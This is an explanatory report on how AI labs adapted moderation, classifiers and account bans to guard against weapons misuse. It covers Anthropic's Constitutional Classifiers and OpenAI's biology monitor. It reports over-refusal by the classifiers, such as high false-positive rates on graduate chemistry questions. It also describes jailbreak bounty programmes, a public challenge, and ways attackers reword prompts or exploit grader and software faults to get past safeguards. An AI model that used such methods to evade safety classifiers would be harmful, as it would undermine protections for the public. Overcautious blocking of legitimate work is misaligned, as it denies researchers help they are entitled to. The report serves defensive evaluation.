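# How AI labs adapted content moderation and account bans to guard against weapons misuse

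## How AI labs handled ordinary abuse before 2025

Content moderation means finding and acting on material or conduct that breaks a service's rules. Social networks, video sites and forums have done it for years, mostly on posts that other people can see. The companies that build large AI models, usually called labs, began moderating when they opened those models to the public, and they largely moderated private conversations between users and the models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, checked these conversations for the abuse that any large online service attracts, such as spam, scams, hate, harassment and sexual material involving children.

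Starting in 2025, both labs added safeguards against users who seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons or with cyberattacks. They describe these safeguards in the terms of ordinary moderation, such as classifiers, reviews and bans. It is less clear whether the newer safeguards also run on the older moderation systems, and answering that requires knowing how those systems worked.

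### From rule to appeal

Moderation starts with a usage policy, the lab's published rules on what people may and may not do with its models. These rules bind users by contract, so a lab can close an account over conduct that no law forbids. This matters for weapons because asking a question about them may be legal. OpenAI reported that all the moderation it undertook on its own initiative between February and December 2024 was based on its own terms and policies. The statement appears in its 2024 transparency report under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online services to account for their moderation.

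Software called a classifier then looks for violations by sorting messages or whole conversations into categories, such as allowed and prohibited. It usually gives each category a score between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as a flag. A low threshold raises recall, the share of prohibited items that the classifier catches. It also flags more harmless items (false positives), which tends to lower precision, the share of flagged items that are truly prohibited. A flag alone is therefore a poor basis for a penalty. OpenAI advises developers in its guide to use scores as signals for their own policies, not as automatic decisions to block. It also warns that even a model's refusal can be flagged if it discusses the harmful subject.

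Flagged conversations and accounts that need judgement go into a review queue, an ordered list of cases waiting for a human decision. At OpenAI in 2024, an automated system recorded each account's violations and sent the user warnings that mentioned possible termination. Staff trained on the usage policies typically identified the individual violations that could end an account through manual review, and internal experts regularly checked their work. The penalty depended on the severity of the violation and the user's track record. Uploading child sexual abuse material could lead to the loss of the account, while a lesser violation might only stop the user from sharing a conversation.

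Bans were the most severe of these responses. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* describes a warning or a blocked reply as the typical response on ChatGPT, and bans as reserved for a very limited set of egregious cases. Banned users can generally appeal, and a person reads the appeal. Some open another account instead. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse* mentions an investigations team that watches for users who do this.

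### OpenAI's moderation endpoint

The best documented classifier of the period is OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a free service that scores developers' text for each category of harm. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) explains how OpenAI built it. The classifier gave eight scores, five for the main categories (sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment) and three for severe subcategories (sexual content involving minors, hateful content that threatens or calls for violence, and extremely graphic violence). Weapons had no category of their own, and "violence" meant content that depicts or supports physical violence, so a calm technical question about how to make a weapon would have fitted none of the eight.

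Much of the paper deals with how rarely harmful content appears. Among sampled user prompts, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful content with threats, so labelling conversations at random yields almost no harmful examples to train the classifier on. Markov and colleagues used active learning, in which the current model helps choose the examples that people label next. They drew a large random sample of production traffic, masked personal information and scored every item with the latest classifier. They then selected three groups: a random portion, to keep the training data representative of real traffic; items that scored above a threshold, which were probably violations; and items that scored near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. Annotators labelled these items, and the team retrained the model on them and repeated the process.

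They measured the gain by comparing the procedure with random sampling. Both runs started from 6,000 labelled public examples and went through three rounds. In each round, they scored 500,000 production samples and sent about 2,000 of them for labelling. Only 3.4% of the randomly chosen samples received any undesired label, compared with about 40% of those chosen by active learning. The largest gain was in threatening hate, which rose from 0.03% to 0.67%, about 22 times as much. But 0.67% of 2,000 is only about thirteen examples, which suggests that a classifier for a very rare harm would learn slowly from live traffic.

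When traffic supplied too few examples, the team generated more with GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, using templates that fixed the subject, narrator, writing level and a required word. Annotators then labelled the results. This helped at the start and in the rarest categories, but adding a large amount of unchecked synthetic text later made the classifier worse. Real data mattered a great deal. On self-harm, a model trained only on public datasets scored 0.063 on the area under the precision-recall curve (a summary of precision and recall over all thresholds, where 1 is perfect). Adding curated synthetic examples and 60,000 labelled samples of production traffic to the training set raised the score to 0.621.

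Because harmful content was rare, measuring how often annotators agreed with an auditor was also a poor way to check their work. An annotator who marked every item as safe would agree with the auditor almost always. For each category, Markov and colleagues therefore audited ten items that annotators had labelled undesired and ten that the model had given a probability above 50% of being undesired. Even so, earlier versions of the model scored "I hate black cats!" as hateful because of the word "black", the model handled misspellings badly, and only about 5% of the training samples were in a language other than English.

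In September 2024, OpenAI replaced the model behind its Moderation API with one built on GPT-4o, which reads images as well as text and performs much better outside English (*Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, 2024). The update added two categories, "illicit", which covers advice on wrongdoing such as shoplifting, and "illicit/violent", which covers wrongdoing that includes violence. OpenAI's current definition of the second category extends to procuring a weapon. It is the public endpoint's closest category to weapons misuse, but it is broad, grouping the purchase of a gun with anything worse. The same model was still in service in mid-2026. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports a score of 0.725 for illicit/violent content on a test set of public data, using the same precision-recall measure, compared with 0.950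 for sexual content. These scores depend on how common violations are in the test set and do not carry over to live traffic. They also do not describe moderation in ChatGPT, where OpenAI uses an internal version of the model.

A larger change was to give the detector the written policy itself. A classifier of the 2022 kind infers the rule from thousands of labelled examples, so a change of policy means new labels and new training. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes an internal OpenAI tool called Safety Reasoner, a reasoning model that reads the policy and the content together and decides whether the content breaks the policy. Staff can then change the rule by editing the text. This method is slower and needs more computing power, and in some launches safety reasoning took up to 16% of total compute. OpenAI also concedes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples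 can still outperform it, and the company still uses both.

### Known images and enforcement teams

Labs use a different tool, hash matching, to detect known images of child sexual abuse. A hash is a short code that software computes from a file. A service computes the hash of every uploaded image and compares it with a database of hashes from images that investigators have already confirmed as illegal. Because the comparison doesn't assess what an image shows, it cannot find new images, so labs also use classifiers. OpenAI scans uploads with both, using technology from Thorn, a child-protection organisation. When a classifier finds a possible case, OpenAI temporarily removes the item and a human moderator examines it. If the moderator judges it illegal, the company reports it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives such reports in the United States.

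Anthropic does the same kind of matching on its own products. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 15,079 reports to NCMEC for January to June 2026. Hash matching of known files produced 12,614 of them, more than four fifths, and a classifier for material not yet in any database produced 2,018. Hash matching is the most mechanical part of child-safety work and probably the part that transfers worst to weapons misuse. It has no obvious counterpart there, because a request for technical help can be worded in countless ways.

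Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, a short early account, describes a dedicated team that enforced the company's usage policy, then called the Acceptable Use Policy. The team kept figures on users and customers who broke the rules, and set thresholds at which a user's record triggered an automated action or a review. Human reviewers decided edge cases and audited the automated systems, including the classifiers. When violations were sufficiently concerning, Anthropic also shared information with government authorities or other labs.

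By August 2025 Anthropic had a Safeguards team with specialists in policy, enforcement, data science, engineering and threat intelligence, the study of who is misusing a service and how. Its classifiers were Claude models, either prompted or specially trained for the task. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) lists one response that social networks do not have. If a classifier flags a likely request for spam or malware, the system can add instructions to Claude's system prompt (the standing text that guides the model's replies) to steer the answer without ending the conversation.

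According to the same account, tests showed that a tool that lets Claude operate a computer could help people produce and distribute spam. Before launching the tool, Anthropic built new detection methods and an option to switch it off for accounts that showed signs of misuse. This practice of testing a capability first and basing enforcement on the results is more often associated with weapons safeguards.

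### What the ban figures count

Anthropic (2025) reported on its Transparency Hub that it banned 1.1 million accounts from July to December 2024, with 36,000 appeals and 1,500 reversals. The count fell to 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), then rose to 1.45 million in the second half, according to the January edition of Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The July edition lists 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, with 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals.

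None of these figures separates weapons misuse from other reasons for a ban, and they may not all count quite the same thing. The two 2025 editions refer to accounts that violated the Usage Policy, while the 2026 editions add violations of the consumer and commercial terms and of the policy on supported regions. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* also lists creating an account from an unsupported location as a ground for a ban, alongside repeated policy violations and breaches of the terms of service. A nearly eightfold rise within half a year might reflect more abuse, better detection, a campaign against accounts from excluded countries or simply growth, and the published totals do not show which. OpenAI's help page on closed accounts is no more specific about weapons. It lists common violations as sexual content, child exploitation, violence and self-harm, scams, and hate, harassment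 and spam, followed by a general entry for other inappropriate or illegal content.

Anthropic reversed about 4% of appealed bans in late 2024 and about 11% in early 2026. These rates can't be used to estimate how many bans were mistaken, because there were only three or four appeals for every hundred bans in both periods, and the people who appeal are not a random sample. A spammer with a thousand accounts has little reason to contest each closure, and an innocent user may give up without appealing.

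### Capability thresholds

Anthropic had already assigned ordinary moderation a role in preventing catastrophe. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing severe risks, sorts safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reprints the ASL-2 Deployment Standard, the baseline under which the company released its models until May 2025. The standard has four items:

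- published model descriptions and an enforced usage policy that restricts, at a minimum, "catastrophic and high harm use cases";
- training models to refuse harmful requests, together with "the use of model enhanced trust and safety detection and enforcement";
- filters and automated checks in products that let customers train a model further;
- channels for reporting dangerous outputs, with a reward for universal jailbreaks, meaning ways of prompting that reliably get past a model's safeguards.

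"Trust and safety" is the industry's usual name for moderation work, so the phrase in the second item places classifiers and account enforcement among the protections against the most serious misuse, well before Anthropic had a classifier specifically for biological weapons. The item sets no standard of performance, so a lab could meet it with a detector that missed a great deal.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance by a lab, that requires stronger safeguards. A model reaches Anthropic's relevant threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education to obtain, produce or deploy CBRN weapons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell short of this threshold but did better than earlier models on test tasks related to biological weapons. Anthropic concluded that an upcoming model might cross the threshold and began to prepare. When it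 released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold but could no longer rule it out, so it applied the ASL-3 standard as a precaution.

The new standard required Anthropic to show that its safeguards were robust to persistent attempts at misuse, which ordinary moderation had never had to be. A spam filter works well if it makes spam unprofitable, but a safeguard against weapons has to hold against one capable person who keeps trying. Anthropic expected such a person to need help over a long process with many exchanges. In response to the new standard, Anthropic introduced classifiers for biological weapons, and OpenAI introduced a reasoning monitor for biology in the same year.

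### Base rates

Apart from determined attackers, there is an arithmetical reason why a good spam detector can make a poor weapons detector. It lies in the base rate, which is how common the prohibited item is in all traffic. Let *b* be the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the share of harmless conversations that the classifier wrongly flags. Then

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

If a classifier catches 90% of abusive conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones, the share of its flags that are correct depends on how common abuse is. If one in 100 of a million conversations is abusive, the classifier catches 9,000 of the 10,000 abusive ones and wrongly flags 990 of the other 990,000, so about 90% of its flags are correct. If only ten of the million are abusive, it catches nine and wrongly flags about 1,000, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct. The table adds a middle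 case, with the rate that Markov and colleagues observed for threatening hate.

| Abusive conversations per million | Caught | Harmless but flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (1 in 100) | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |
| 170 (0.017%) | 153 | 1,000 | 13% |
| 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

The classifier is equally good in all three rows, but its flags justify different actions in each. At 90% precision, a lab might send automatic warnings and let appeals correct the mistakes. At 1%, automatic bans would remove more than a hundred innocent users for each guilty one. To make half the flags in the last row correct, the lab would have to cut the false-positive rate from one in 1,000 to about one in 110,000. It could instead add a second, slower check after the first, or choose an action that does little harm when a flag is wrong.

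A classifier will probably do worse on real traffic than in the example. False positives cluster in neighbouring subjects, so the users wrongly flagged by a biological weapons classifier will mostly be biologists, whose work is often dual-use, meaning that it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. A recall of 90% on a fixed test set will not hold against someone who rewords a request until it passes. The tenth of cases missed amounts to a thousand pieces of ordinary abuse in the first row and a single conversation in the last, but that conversation may be the most important one to catch.

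### What a lab could reuse

A moderation system has five parts: the rule, the detector, the reviewer who judges what the detector finds, the action that follows, and the access the lab gives to exempt users. A lab adapting its system to guard against weapons misuse can keep some of these parts while it rebuilds others.

The last of these existed before 2025, but in a form that suited other needs. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, runs its own abuse monitoring on them, including human review of flagged prompts. Under Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service*, customers could apply for an exemption if they handled confidential or legally regulated data and the likelihood of misuse was low. Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring* confirms that human review does not take place for customers with that approval. A virologist instead needs permission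 to work on a subject where the potential for misuse is high, and the lab granting it has reason to keep monitoring that work.

Public documents seldom reveal whether two safeguards share code or staff. OpenAI has written that, for biology and self-harm, it runs models like those in its Moderation API as a fast first filter and passes what they catch to Safety Reasoner. This is unusually specific, but it does not establish whether the biology filter was developed from the moderation model or only resembles it in size and design. Anthropic describes a single Safeguards team whose work ranges from spam and child safety to testing whether Claude could help with CBRN weapons. It does not say whether the same people review both suspected fraud accounts and suspected weapons cases.

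## Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers of May 2025

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added two new classifiers, which it calls Constitutional Classifiers. One checks what the user sends, the other checks Claude's reply as Claude produces it, and either can stop the exchange. At launch they covered only biological weapons, although the company was considering other CBRN threats. Anthropic's report on activating ASL-3 describes the measures, and its companion, *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), argues that they meet the ASL-3 standard.

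### A threat that takes weeks

Anthropic began with a threat model, an account of who might misuse the system and what they would need from it. It took advice from the consultancy Deloitte, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and a meeting of experts convened by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Anthropic focused on the non-expert described in its capability threshold, who would need weeks or months to make a weapon and could fail at many steps. Claude would therefore be useful to such a person mainly for advice on dozens of questions.

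Claude's training already leads it to refuse such questions, so the person also needs a jailbreak. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025), the paper in which Anthropic's researchers introduced the method, lists three conditions that a jailbreak must meet to help a novice much. The answers must be reliably correct, because a novice can't check them, they must cover the great majority of the questions that come up, and they must be specific and detailed. A universal jailbreak meets all three conditions and in effect gives the user a model without safeguards, so Anthropic focused on blocking universal jailbreaks.

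This choice also determines what the classifiers may let through. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that the new measures were not aimed at non-universal jailbreaks or single facts that anyone can look up. Ordinary moderation seldom makes such exceptions. A single answer about a pathogen matters mostly as part of a series, unlike an image of child abuse, which breaks the rules by itself.

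Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, was disappointed by this focus. He thought a jailbreak that worked for only some of the test questions would still have exposed worrying gaps. Whether he is right depends on how much missing answers reduce an attacker's chance of success. Sharma and colleagues illustrate their case for the focus with a simple model of a process in which every step must succeed. A novice has a 95% chance of completing a step when given full detail and a 50% chance when given half the detail. Based on their most successful attacker, they assume that a guarded model gives full detail 60% of the time and half the detail otherwise, so the average chance is 77% per step. Over fifty steps, the novice's chance of finishing falls from about 8% with full detail at every step to about two in a million with the guarded model.

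The size of that drop depends on the number of steps and on the assumption that a single failure ends the attempt. With three steps, the same figures give a fall from 86% to 46%. Sharma and colleagues concede that a real novice could often recover from a mistake by asking again. Anthropic says these processes frequently have one or more bottlenecks, and if most of the difficulty lies in a few steps, a partial jailbreak that covers them would help an attacker considerably. Anthropic also acknowledges that someone might quickly obtain a useful plan and carry it out without further help. It provisionally left such cases out of its main analysis because it thought sustained advice was much more likely to matter.

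### From written rules to a classifier

The method starts with a constitution, a set of rules in ordinary language. The constitution for Claude Opus 4 sorted uses into three groups: prohibited, potentially permissible but relevant to the threat model, and clearly permitted. The example constitution that Sharma and colleagues published concerns chemical weapons and has only two lists. The harmful list includes obtaining or purifying restricted chemicals, and the harmless list includes school chemistry, cooking and water purification.

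The harmless list also includes harmful topics, such as phishing scams, counterfeit money and ransomware, because they have nothing to do with chemical weapons. The classifier learns to let them through, so Claude's own refusals and ordinary moderation have to handle them.

Next, Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" language model, one not trained to refuse requests, to turn the rules into training examples. The model writes requests for every category in the constitution, then harmful and harmless replies, and another model filters out accidental refusals. Software then creates more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. For some versions, the team also had a model invent new attacks. Finally, the team added harmless queries, which came from outside contractors it commissioned and not from users' conversations.

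The harmless examples were as necessary as the harmful ones. In one experiment, including examples made from the harmless list improved the classifiers' robustness by over 40%, probably because they helped the classifiers distinguish harmless content from harmful content. Without them, the team would have to accept either many false positives or a threshold so high that attacks get through.

The third step is fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing language model further on a narrow task. Sharma and colleagues found that a model with only its initial training was a better starting point than one that Anthropic had also trained to be harmless. They suspect that the harmless model has a broad idea of harm, which might include any talk of explosives, and that this interferes with the narrow definition in the constitution.

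The two classifiers work differently. The input classifier reads the whole prompt inside a template that states the task, and gives a verdict. The output classifier has to judge a reply that is not yet complete, so it produces a new score after every token, the small unit of text in which language models write. For a reply of *T* tokens with the label *y* (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), training minimises

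*L* = *λN* + Σ *B*(*y*, *p*ₜ), summed over *t* = 1, …, *T*.

*p*ₜ is the classifier's estimate, from the first *t* tokens, of the probability that the complete reply is harmful. *B* is the binary cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as this estimate departs from the label. *N* is the usual next-token prediction loss, which the team included to stabilise training, and *λ* is its weight. Because the sum covers every position, a classifier that recognises a harmful reply late incurs a penalty for all the earlier tokens.

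In use, the system stops a reply as soon as a score passes the threshold, and the stop can't be reversed. The outcome therefore depends on the highest score so far, so during training the team gradually replaced the score at each token with this running maximum. To check whether the system stops replies early enough, they examined 10,000 replies to jailbreak attempts. The system blocked 96.7% of them, and in 1.17% of the attempts harmful detail appeared before it stopped the reply.

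OpenAI built its older moderation models in roughly the opposite order. Markov and colleagues began with real traffic, had people label it and used synthetic text to fill the gaps, whereas Anthropic began with rules and used real traffic to check the result. The most likely reason for the difference is that examples of weapons development are rare. They would be even harder to collect than examples of threatening hate, and a lab would hardly want to wait for real attempts. A lab can generate as many examples as it wants from a constitution. If it changes the rules, it must generate new examples and retrain the classifier, but it does not need another round of human labelling.

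Anthropic's approach still resembles OpenAI's, and Sharma and colleagues cite the OpenAI paper as earlier work that also used synthetic data. Some of OpenAI's synthetic data served the same purpose as Anthropic's harmless list. To stop their model from treating the mere mention of a group as hateful, Markov and colleagues filled templates for negative sentences sometimes with groups of people and sometimes with objects. Adding 69,000 of these examples raised the score for hateful content on the precision-recall measure from 0.417 to 0.551. OpenAI was thus pairing harmful examples with similar harmless ones for ordinary moderation before anyone applied the idea to weapons.

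### The invited study

Anthropic first tried the method on a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes for security flaws, it invited 405 of 800 applicants to attack the system over two months. They received ten CBRN questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten. Only 183 were active, which meant sending at least 15 queries and triggering the classifiers at least three times. From usage logs, Sharma and colleagues estimated that participants spent about 4,700 hours (90% confidence interval about 3,200 to 7,400), so they claim "over 3,000" hours.

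A language model compared each answer with an unguarded model's answer to the same question and passed it if it contained at least half as much of the relevant detail. None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, though nine passed on more than six. When answers had to match the unguarded model's full detail, no participant passed on more than six questions, even with all their reports combined. One report at first seemed to succeed completely, but the team found that a fault in the surrounding software had let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier flagged the reply.

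Sharma and colleagues believe the highest-scoring reports mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading and gave less real help than their scores suggest. That favours the classifiers, but it also means the grader was an unreliable measure of danger, and Anthropic relied on similar graders in its later tests.

The prototype's larger problem was that it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which was too much for a commercial product. For the next version, the team expanded the list of harmless content, reset the thresholds and built the classifiers on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model. This version covered chemical weapons, and in tests it cut the success rate of automated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. In a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, though chemists would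 have seen a larger increase.

| Material checked | Effect of the chemical weapons classifiers |
|---|---|
| Claude.ai conversations | refusals up 0.38 percentage points |
| Everyday conversations about chemistry | a further 3.4% refused |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test | 1.5% false positives |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level test | 26% false positives |

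The average is low because few people ask about advanced chemistry. The team attributes these mistakes to the classifiers' limited understanding of the subject, since larger classifiers made fewer of them at the same level of robustness.

Base rates help explain why the system blocks replies rather than banning users. An increase of 0.38 percentage points in the refusal rate means 3,800 extra refusals per million conversations. If ten of those million conversations concerned weapons and the classifiers caught them all, fewer than 0.3% of the refusals would be correct, but each user refused by mistake would lose only an answer.

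The classifiers also added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Sharma and colleagues calculated this from Anthropic's prices and a sample in which the average conversation had about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 of output. Nearly all of the added cost therefore came from reading long prompts a second time. Anthropic later developed a cheaper second generation of classifiers.

### The public challenge

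From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to make a model guarded by chemical weapons classifiers answer eight questions. An automated grader told participants whether each answer contained enough detail to pass. Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports 13,960 users and more than 10,000 hours of attempts. The 339 users who passed the first question account for about 3,700 of those hours. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total.

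According to the safeguards report, the four who answered all the questions each needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50. Anthropic presents this as the effort that a universal jailbreak requires. When it judged the contest, however, the company accepted only one of the four as having a universal jailbreak and called a second borderline. The other two had used methods that did not qualify. Fifty hours is therefore the average time needed to pass the test, and only one or two of the four cases are evidence of how long a universal jailbreak takes.

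Fifty hours is not long for someone who expects to spend months on a weapon, but the winners had help that such a person would lack. The grader told participants immediately whether an answer was correct, whereas a real attacker could find out only by trying it. Participants needed this feedback, since the sixth question took at least 40 rounds of it. Even those who had solved seven questions spent at least three hours on the last. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout the week, but in normal operation it could have studied the attacks and retrained the classifiers against them.

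Anthropic also argues that jailbreaks make the model's answers worse. Its grader counted how many expected details each answer contained, and on seven of the eight questions the successful jailbreaks averaged between 59% and 75% of the unguarded model's score. On the second question they scored slightly higher than the unguarded model, 4.8 against 4.4, although the report calls the unguarded scores "consistently much higher". The company admits that participants probably moved on as soon as they had a passing score. The gap may therefore reflect when participants stopped as much as how much detail the jailbreaks could extract.

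A small trial gives more direct evidence. Anthropic asked 24 people with a scientific or technical background but no experience in biology to plan how to acquire an infectious virus, and people with biosecurity experience graded the plans. Eight participants had only the internet, eight had an unguarded model, and eight had a guarded model with a jailbreak that an expert had developed. The group with the guarded model did no better than the group with only the internet, while the group with the unguarded model did significantly better than both. With only eight people per group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Technical problems also disrupted the work of the group with the guarded model, so Anthropic gave them an extra day. The company cautions against extending the result to other jailbreaks.

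### The classifiers that went into service

None of these attacks targeted the classifiers that Anthropic deployed. Anthropic acknowledged in its safeguards report that the deployed classifiers were smaller than those in the earlier tests and had a lower target for false positives, so they might be less robust than the results imply. The earlier tests also covered chemical weapons rather than biological ones. This difference could matter a good deal, because in the invited study only four reports succeeded on the hardest question, while more than thirty succeeded on the easiest.

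Anthropic's pre-release tests partly close the gap. Anthropic replayed successful attacks from its earlier bounty programme, and the new system blocked 98.3% of them, compared with 93.1% for the system that had withstood thousands of hours of attacks. The new system also blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 variations of 25 harmful biology questions. These are good results for smaller classifiers, but the tests used fixed sets of known attacks, and a person who sees an attempt fail can change it.

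The new system blocked every question from an internal trial on planning an attack, but only 64.6% of the items in WMDP, a public test of hazardous knowledge, and 72.3% of those in the Virology Capabilities Test. Anthropic did not expect it to block every item in these two tests, because both deliberately leave out the most dangerous questions. The lower rates may therefore reflect the narrow scope Anthropic intended for the classifiers. Outsiders cannot confirm this because the company keeps the details of its threat models internal.

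### What rested on ordinary moderation

Anthropic kept its existing ASL-2 safeguards, including enforcement, when it added the classifiers, and much of what happens after a block seems to depend on those safeguards. Neither ASL-3 report specifies a penalty for an account that repeatedly triggers the classifiers. After the public challenge, Anthropic suggested that it could monitor traffic for such users and investigate them more closely, as its enforcement team already did with people who broke other rules.

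In addition to its real-time classifiers, Anthropic runs offline monitoring, in which other classifiers analyse conversations after they have taken place. These can be larger and slower because no user is waiting for them, but they run too late to block a reply. Anthropic mainly uses them to measure how often the real-time classifiers miss an attack or block a harmless request. They can analyse only the data Anthropic retains. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it had completed an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards.

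ASL-2 also included a bounty for universal jailbreaks. For the new classifiers, Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000, depending on the quality and breadth of the jailbreak. It calculated that the top reward would pay $520 an hour for fifty hours of skilled work. Anthropic hoped the bounty would lead people to report jailbreaks rather than sell them. Outside firms also monitor forums and black markets for jailbreaks being sold.

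When Anthropic learns of a jailbreak, it has a language model write many variations and trains a new classifier on them. The company tested this procedure on about 16,000 prompts from its earlier study, training on the first half and testing on the second. The share of successful attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, although deploying it could take days. Retraining also raised false positives on graduate-level biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Each new round could therefore make the model a little worse for biologists, though Anthropic thinks that adding more harmless biology to the training data would reduce these errors.

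Anthropic lifts the block for some biologists by exempting organisations with which it has an established relationship from certain classifier actions. It first checks manually that they are legitimate, have adequate security and have "a history of compliance with our usage policy". Because of this last condition, enforcement records that once served to decide whom to ban now also help to decide whom to trust with dangerous subjects. Anthropic still monitors these organisations, unlike the Azure customers whom Microsoft exempted from human review, and can switch the classifiers back on if it sees signs of misuse. It also watches for leaks of their access keys, because anyone with a stolen key also gets the exemption.

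### Anthropic's reading of its own standard

Anthropic interpreted the ASL-3 requirement of robustness to persistent misuse to mean that it must identify the most salient and likely paths by which AI could help someone obtain and use a CBRN weapon, and put significant obstacles in those paths. It considered and rejected stricter readings that would have required the safeguards to cover unlikely paths as well or to stop the likely ones every time.

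Anthropic had several reasons for its reading of the standard. Nobody has solid statistics on how often AI would help someone build such a weapon, so a numerical target would have little basis. The standard requires monitoring and rapid repair, which would be pointless if no attack were ever supposed to succeed. The wider policy calls for measures that are proportional and improve over time, and Anthropic thought the burdens of a stricter reading would outweigh the benefits. The company also said that when it wrote the standard, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak, and its aim was to end that.

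The argument about repair is the most convincing because it follows from the text of the standard. The argument about statistics is weaker, because a lab can set a target for the safeguard itself even if it doesn't know the overall risk. For example, it could set the number of hours that a skilled team must spend attacking the safeguard without success. Anthropic's policy sets no such target. It requires tests showing that attackers with realistic resources are "highly unlikely" to consistently extract seriously dangerous help, but a footnote leaves open the number of hours and the criteria for passing, so Anthropic interpreted its own standard and judged whether it had complied.

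Anthropic predicted that highly effective universal jailbreaks would be publicly available on at most one day in every five to ten, and that even these would probably degrade the answers. Such limited access would seriously hinder an attacker who needs steady advice for months, but not one who needs only a day or two of good answers. The company acknowledges that its protection is weaker against threats that require little guidance and against routes to a weapon that it did not concentrate on.

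The tests are good evidence that universal jailbreaks became much harder to find, which is what Anthropic meant by meeting the standard. They are weaker evidence that the classifiers were robust in the everyday sense, because one participant found a universal jailbreak within a week and no comparable group had attacked the final biological classifiers.

Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 in July, consists mostly of recommendations for the industry, a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, and moves its notes on the ASLs to an appendix. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic is still committed, whatever its competitors do, to protections at least as strong as ASL-3, including classifiers, for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds. When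 Anthropic introduced the new policy in February 2026, it counted the ASL-3 standard among its successes because the standard had pushed the company to develop the classifiers and had proved feasible to implement.

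## OpenAI's biology monitor for ChatGPT agent

On 17 July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse websites, run code and carry out multi-step tasks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, rates a model's biological capability as High if the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety report that accompanied the release, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could do so. But its earlier models had come close to the threshold, and it thought several small improvements could together bring a model over it. It therefore applied the High safeguards as a precaution, much as Anthropic had done with Claude Opus 4 two months earlier.

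Anthropic trained classifiers on examples generated from its written rules, whereas OpenAI used a reasoning model to compare each reply with written rules. Anthropic's reports specified no penalty for users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers, but OpenAI made bans part of its argument that the agent was safe to release.

### Threat model and taxonomy

OpenAI worked with specialists in biosecurity, virology and computational biology, including members of SecureBio, to decide what to block. They concentrated on two ways the agent could contribute to serious harm. The agent could help a novice acquire or make a known biological threat and use it, which defines the High threshold. It could also help an expert create, modify and deploy one. Anthropic had focused on non-experts, and OpenAI added the expert case because the specialists raised it.

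The group then mapped the stages of turning a known respiratory virus into a weapon and collected dozens of tactics that attackers might use. They called a step critical if failing at it would stop attackers or slow them greatly, several types of attacker would share it, and AI would be a central help with it. Like Anthropic, OpenAI concluded that an attacker would have to question the model persistently for weeks or months.

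OpenAI also listed weaknesses that an attacker might exploit. These include jailbreaks and gaps in the policy, as well as three kinds of account abuse that spam and fraud teams have long dealt with: using several accounts, taking over someone else's account and returning after a ban.

This work produced a taxonomy that sorts biological content by how dangerous it would be to share. Its most important classes are as follows.

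| Class | What it covers | What the public should get |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weaponization | Help that OpenAI associates with real weapons work and considers unlikely to have a legitimate use | A refusal |
| High-risk dual-use biology | Help that would meaningfully advance the design, modification, growth, stabilisation or deployment of a self-replicating biological agent, even for a vaccine or a drug | A general answer without actionable detail |
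| Low-risk dual-use biology | General explanations and concepts that would not directly enable someone to do laboratory work or obtain materials | An answer |

Unlike most rules on ordinary abuse, the policy's middle class depends on how much an answer would help, not on what the user intends, so a vaccine researcher and an attacker who ask the same question should get the same general reply. Many more people have a good reason to want help with a virology experiment than with a phishing email. OpenAI concedes that experts do not fully agree on where the boundary lies. It says that its policy is cautious and that needless refusals are the more likely mistake.

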